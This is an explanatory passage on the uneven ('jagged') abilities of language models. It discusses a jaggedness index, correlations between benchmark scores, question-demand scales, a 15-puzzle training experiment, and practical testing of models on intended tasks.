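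## What the cases share and how else to predict performance

Forecasters, employers and ordinary users have misjudged language models by relying on what they know about people. The table below compares the nine cases and labels people's expectations of the models "too high" or "too low".

| Case | Expectation | Form | Error | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ciphers | A model that can undo one shift can undo another | Near variants | Too high | Probably gone for plain ciphers, but nobody has published a test |
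| Altered school problems | A solved problem stays solved when a detail changes | Near variants | Too high | Mostly gone, though hidden requirements still cause errors |
| False-belief stories | A model that follows the usual plot can follow a changed one | Near variants | Too high | Unclear, because models may have trained on the stories |
| Definitions | A model that defines a concept can use it | Explaining and applying | Too high | Smaller in newer models, but nobody has repeated the main test |
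| Professional exams | A model that passes the exam can do the job | Explaining and applying; hard implies easy | Too high | Persists in realistic assignments |
| Users' predictions | What is easier for people is easier for the model | Hard implies easy; failing easy implies failing hard | Both | Unknown for current users and models |
| Tower of Hanoi | A model that fails a child's puzzle cannot reason | Failing easy implies failing hard | Too low | Unknown for the strongest models, which can write a program for it |
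| Elementary questions | A model that proves theorems can count | Hard implies easy | Too high | Persists, but rarely in the best models |
| Forecasts | Machines will master last what people find hardest | Failing easy implies failing hard | Mostly too low | Persists, but human difficulty explains only part of it |

As models have improved, it has become safer to expect a model that solves a problem to solve near variants of it. Changing the names and numbers hardly affects the strongest models' performance, but the gap between passing an exam and doing the job is still wide. One likely reason is that a general method solves a sum with any numbers, while a job requires many things that the exam doesn't test.

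The nine cases can't show how uneven models are overall, because researchers found many of them by looking for failures. A fair measure needs tasks chosen for some reason other than finding failures.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on unevenness. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first express a model's result on each task as

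z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)²],

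where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's average z. A model that is one standard deviation better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does a model that is one standard deviation worse at everything.

Their example uses the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students, and the original set of Chollet's grid puzzles. Students averaged 6.24 points on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z is 6.96 / 3.5, or 1.99. People averaged 64.2 percent on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 percent, so its z is −1.02.

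| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. The newer model did better on both tasks, and its scores were closer together because it improved more on the puzzles.

Two tasks are too few to support conclusions about these models in general, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores come from students who had qualified for a hard contest, while the puzzle scores come from people in general. Most adults would solve very few of the contest problems, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be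 about 2.0 and 1.3.

The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. Full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes would still have an index of 0.47. On tests with maximum scores further above the human average, a model far better than people at everything would reach the cap every time, and its index would be 0 however uneven its abilities were. A falling index may therefore mean only that a model's scores have reached the top of the scale.

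Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". People's abilities are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as perfectly smooth. That makes the index a reasonable measure of how wrong the human-profile assumption is for a given model and set of tasks. The index doesn't show which tasks the model is bad at, so a user would also need the separate scores.

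### What correlated scores do and don't show

Test scores correlate even more strongly in models than in people, which could be used to defend the human-profile assumption. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed the results of 591 models on 12 tests, ranging from common sense to school mathematics and academic subjects. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A single general factor, meaning one number per model that helps predict all its scores, accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. In people, the figure is usually 40 to 50 percent.

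Epoch AI found the same pattern by ranking models on each benchmark and comparing the rankings. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of the correlation between tests comes from differences in the models' age. Older models are worse at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the sample includes models from several years. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) corrected the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks for release date, and the share of variation that the main factor explained fell from 90 to 77 percent. A model that does better on one benchmark than others from the same period therefore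 still tends to do better on the other benchmarks.

Krakauer argues that the general factor hides more specialized abilities, partly because most of the correlations turn negative once the factor is removed. But removing a factor to which five tests contribute about equally forces the remaining correlations to average around −0.25, whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The general factor also looked weaker among recent reasoning models, but that comparison included only four.

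The correlations are real, but they don't mean that any single model has a human-like profile of abilities. Suppose that three models solve 60, 70 and 80 percent of the problems in a mathematics contest and read 10, 20 and 30 percent of clocks correctly. Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet each model is much better at contest mathematics than at reading clocks, while almost all people are better at reading clocks. The correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other, so it would be the same if each model read 50 percentage points more of the clocks correctly.

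In the Rasch model, a general factor is a reason to give each language model a single ability, θ, but not to assume that a task's difficulty, b, is the same for models as for people.

The correlations do support comparisons between models. If one model beats another on ten varied benchmarks, it will probably beat it on an eleventh. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and fits a curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model at any level of the index. A forecaster can use such a curve to estimate how well the next model will do. But the curve comes from earlier models' results on that benchmark, and nobody could have drawn it from human results.

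How much to trust such estimates on an unfamiliar task depends on why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores.

A smaller pattern in the data slightly favors the second explanation. Apart from their overall level, models differed most in whether they were better at agent tasks or at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that leaned most toward agent tasks were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. If working on agents had improved everything equally, this difference shouldn't have appeared. But the pattern was borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.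 If the second explanation is right, the general factor could be a poor guide to tasks that no developer has worked on, where users also have the least other evidence.

### Rating what each question requires

Even with a reliable estimate of a model's average score, a user can't tell which questions the model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions from what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales that start at 0 and run to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover broad fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The researchers also rated how hard each answer was to guess.

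GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. A false-belief story might require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Ability is measured separately on each scale, so the method doesn't assume that a model strong in one area will be strong in another.

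The ratings help explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives the example of a small DeepSeek model that solved 90.5 percent of GSM8K but 13.3 percent of a set of hard olympiad problems. Both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic, while the olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the model reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all.

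To predict success, the researchers trained a separate statistical program on the ratings and on one model's right and wrong answers. They measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy, which is the same for every question.

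| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On new benchmarks, the program picked the right question from such a pair about three times in four. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about 88 percent accurate on unfamiliar tasks. That number seems to be the AUROC for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct.

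The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which are the kind that matters most now. Zhou and colleagues think the predictions were less accurate on new tasks and benchmarks mainly because the questions they used to build the predictor weren't varied enough to cover the many combinations of demands. Few of those questions were hard enough to make the best models fail, and the strongest models of late 2026 would require even harder ones. The scales also apply only to text, while most of the errors in Google's exam of easy questions involved pictures.

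The program was better at estimating how many questions a model would get right than at predicting which ones. When it gave a set of questions a 70 percent chance of success, the share the model got right was typically within about four percentage points of 70 percent, even on new benchmarks. A company could use such estimates to choose between models, but would still have to check individual answers.

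The success of the scales also suggests that human judgments of difficulty are more useful for comparing tasks that need the same ability than for comparing different abilities. On each scale, models failed more often as the required level rose, and people can understand and apply the levels. So a person who judges one logic problem harder than another will often be right about models too, but the judgment that logic is harder than counting is much less likely to hold for models.

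### Predicting from the training data

Even the first kind of judgment can fail if something easy is missing from a model's training. This is hard to establish for a large commercial model because outsiders can't see the training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided the problem by training a small language model from scratch on data he made himself.

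The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty space until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each with a program. He wrote each solution as a sequence of symbols listing the 16 squares of the starting board and then the tile that moved at each step. The model trained only on these sequences, by predicting the next symbol.

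It then solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new scrambled boards. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent, so a user could not have spotted the errors from its confidence.

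This happened because of the training data. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million probably includes none. The model had trained on a million last moves, one per solution, but always after a long series of other moves. Because the sentences spell out only the starting board, the model had almost certainly never seen a nearly solved board written out. Such a board, though it looks trivial to a person, was therefore less like the training data than a thoroughly scrambled one.

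Rating the puzzle's demands would not have predicted this failure, because a board one move from the end requires less of every ability than a scrambled one does. Someone who knew how Bhatia chose the training boards could have predicted it. His model is tiny and has learned only one thing, and adding some easy boards to its training would presumably fix the problem. Large models train on plenty of easy material, so their gaps should be rarer and harder to find. But the experiment shows that a model can have a general method for hard problems and still fail the easiest ones, only because of which examples it was trained on.

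Ku and colleagues recommend predicting a model's behavior from its training objective, because developers choose the objective and so understand it much better than they understand the finished network. This approach worked for predicting how GPT-4 handles rare ciphers, but for commercial models, researchers have to guess how common a task was in training.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) gives another indication of how training limits what a model can carry over to new cases. The researchers taught people and models a made-up verb, "blorked". Anyone who hears "It blorked that" can work out that "That was blorked by it" is also English, without knowing what blorking is. The experiment tested whether models can do the same.

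In training, participants saw only active sentences and learned which nouns could blork and which could be blorked. In the first experiment, the nouns that could blork named white things and the others named red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". The 40 people in each experiment placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but all the models did worse in the passive.

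In a third experiment, the sentences described people blorking drinks, so the new verb behaved like "drink" or "sip". Some of the models, including BERT and a small version of Llama 3.2, did at least as well in the passive, but others, such as GPT-2, still did worse. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend a pattern to a new word by treating it like a familiar word with a similar meaning, while people can also rely on grammatical form alone.

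The largest of these models had 2.8 billion weights, a small fraction of GPT-3's, so the results may not hold for any leading model. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 118 people they recruited, mostly because they hadn't learned the pattern in the active sentences. That seems fair, since nobody can extend a pattern they haven't learned, but the results therefore describe successful learners and not people in general. For small models at least, the study supports a more specific prediction than task frequency does. Success on one variant is more likely to carry over to a new one if the new one resembles something the model already handles.

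### Testing the intended task

An employer who wants to know whether a model can process insurance claims can test it on some. The test requires no theory of what abilities the work involves and no assumption that the model resembles a person or another model, but it does require enough claims. A model that gets 1 percent of claims wrong will get 300 in a row right about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a perfect result on 300 claims is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent.

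The 300 claims have to be different from one another because the leading models tend to repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again. Testing 30 claims ten times each therefore reveals little more than testing them once, and a model that gets all 30 right could still have an error rate of almost 10 percent.

The test should also match the way people will use the model. GPT-6 Astra passed twice as many spreadsheet tasks in one program as in another, and the participants in the Oxford trial did much worse than the models they consulted. If customers will describe their own accidents to the model, the test needs to include real customers. The employer should repeat the test when the developer replaces the model, because a new version may make different mistakes even if it makes fewer.

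A random sample will probably miss rare cases. If one claim in a thousand involves an unusual circumstance, a random sample of 300 claims will include none of them about 74 percent of the time. The tester has to add some deliberately, and the other methods can help choose them. The tester could use ratings of what each claim requires to find the most demanding ones, and could reason from the training data to find claims that look simple but are unlike anything people usually write about, such as a form with nothing to correct.

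Testing is much harder when nobody knows the right answer yet, as with advice on which brand to invest in. A consulting firm could use old cases whose outcomes it knows, but the model may have trained on news about those brands. Invented cases, like the one in the consulting experiment, avoid this problem, but they are useful tests only if they are as complicated as real ones. Otherwise the firm has to record the model's recommendations and wait to see what happens, and by then it will probably be using a different model.
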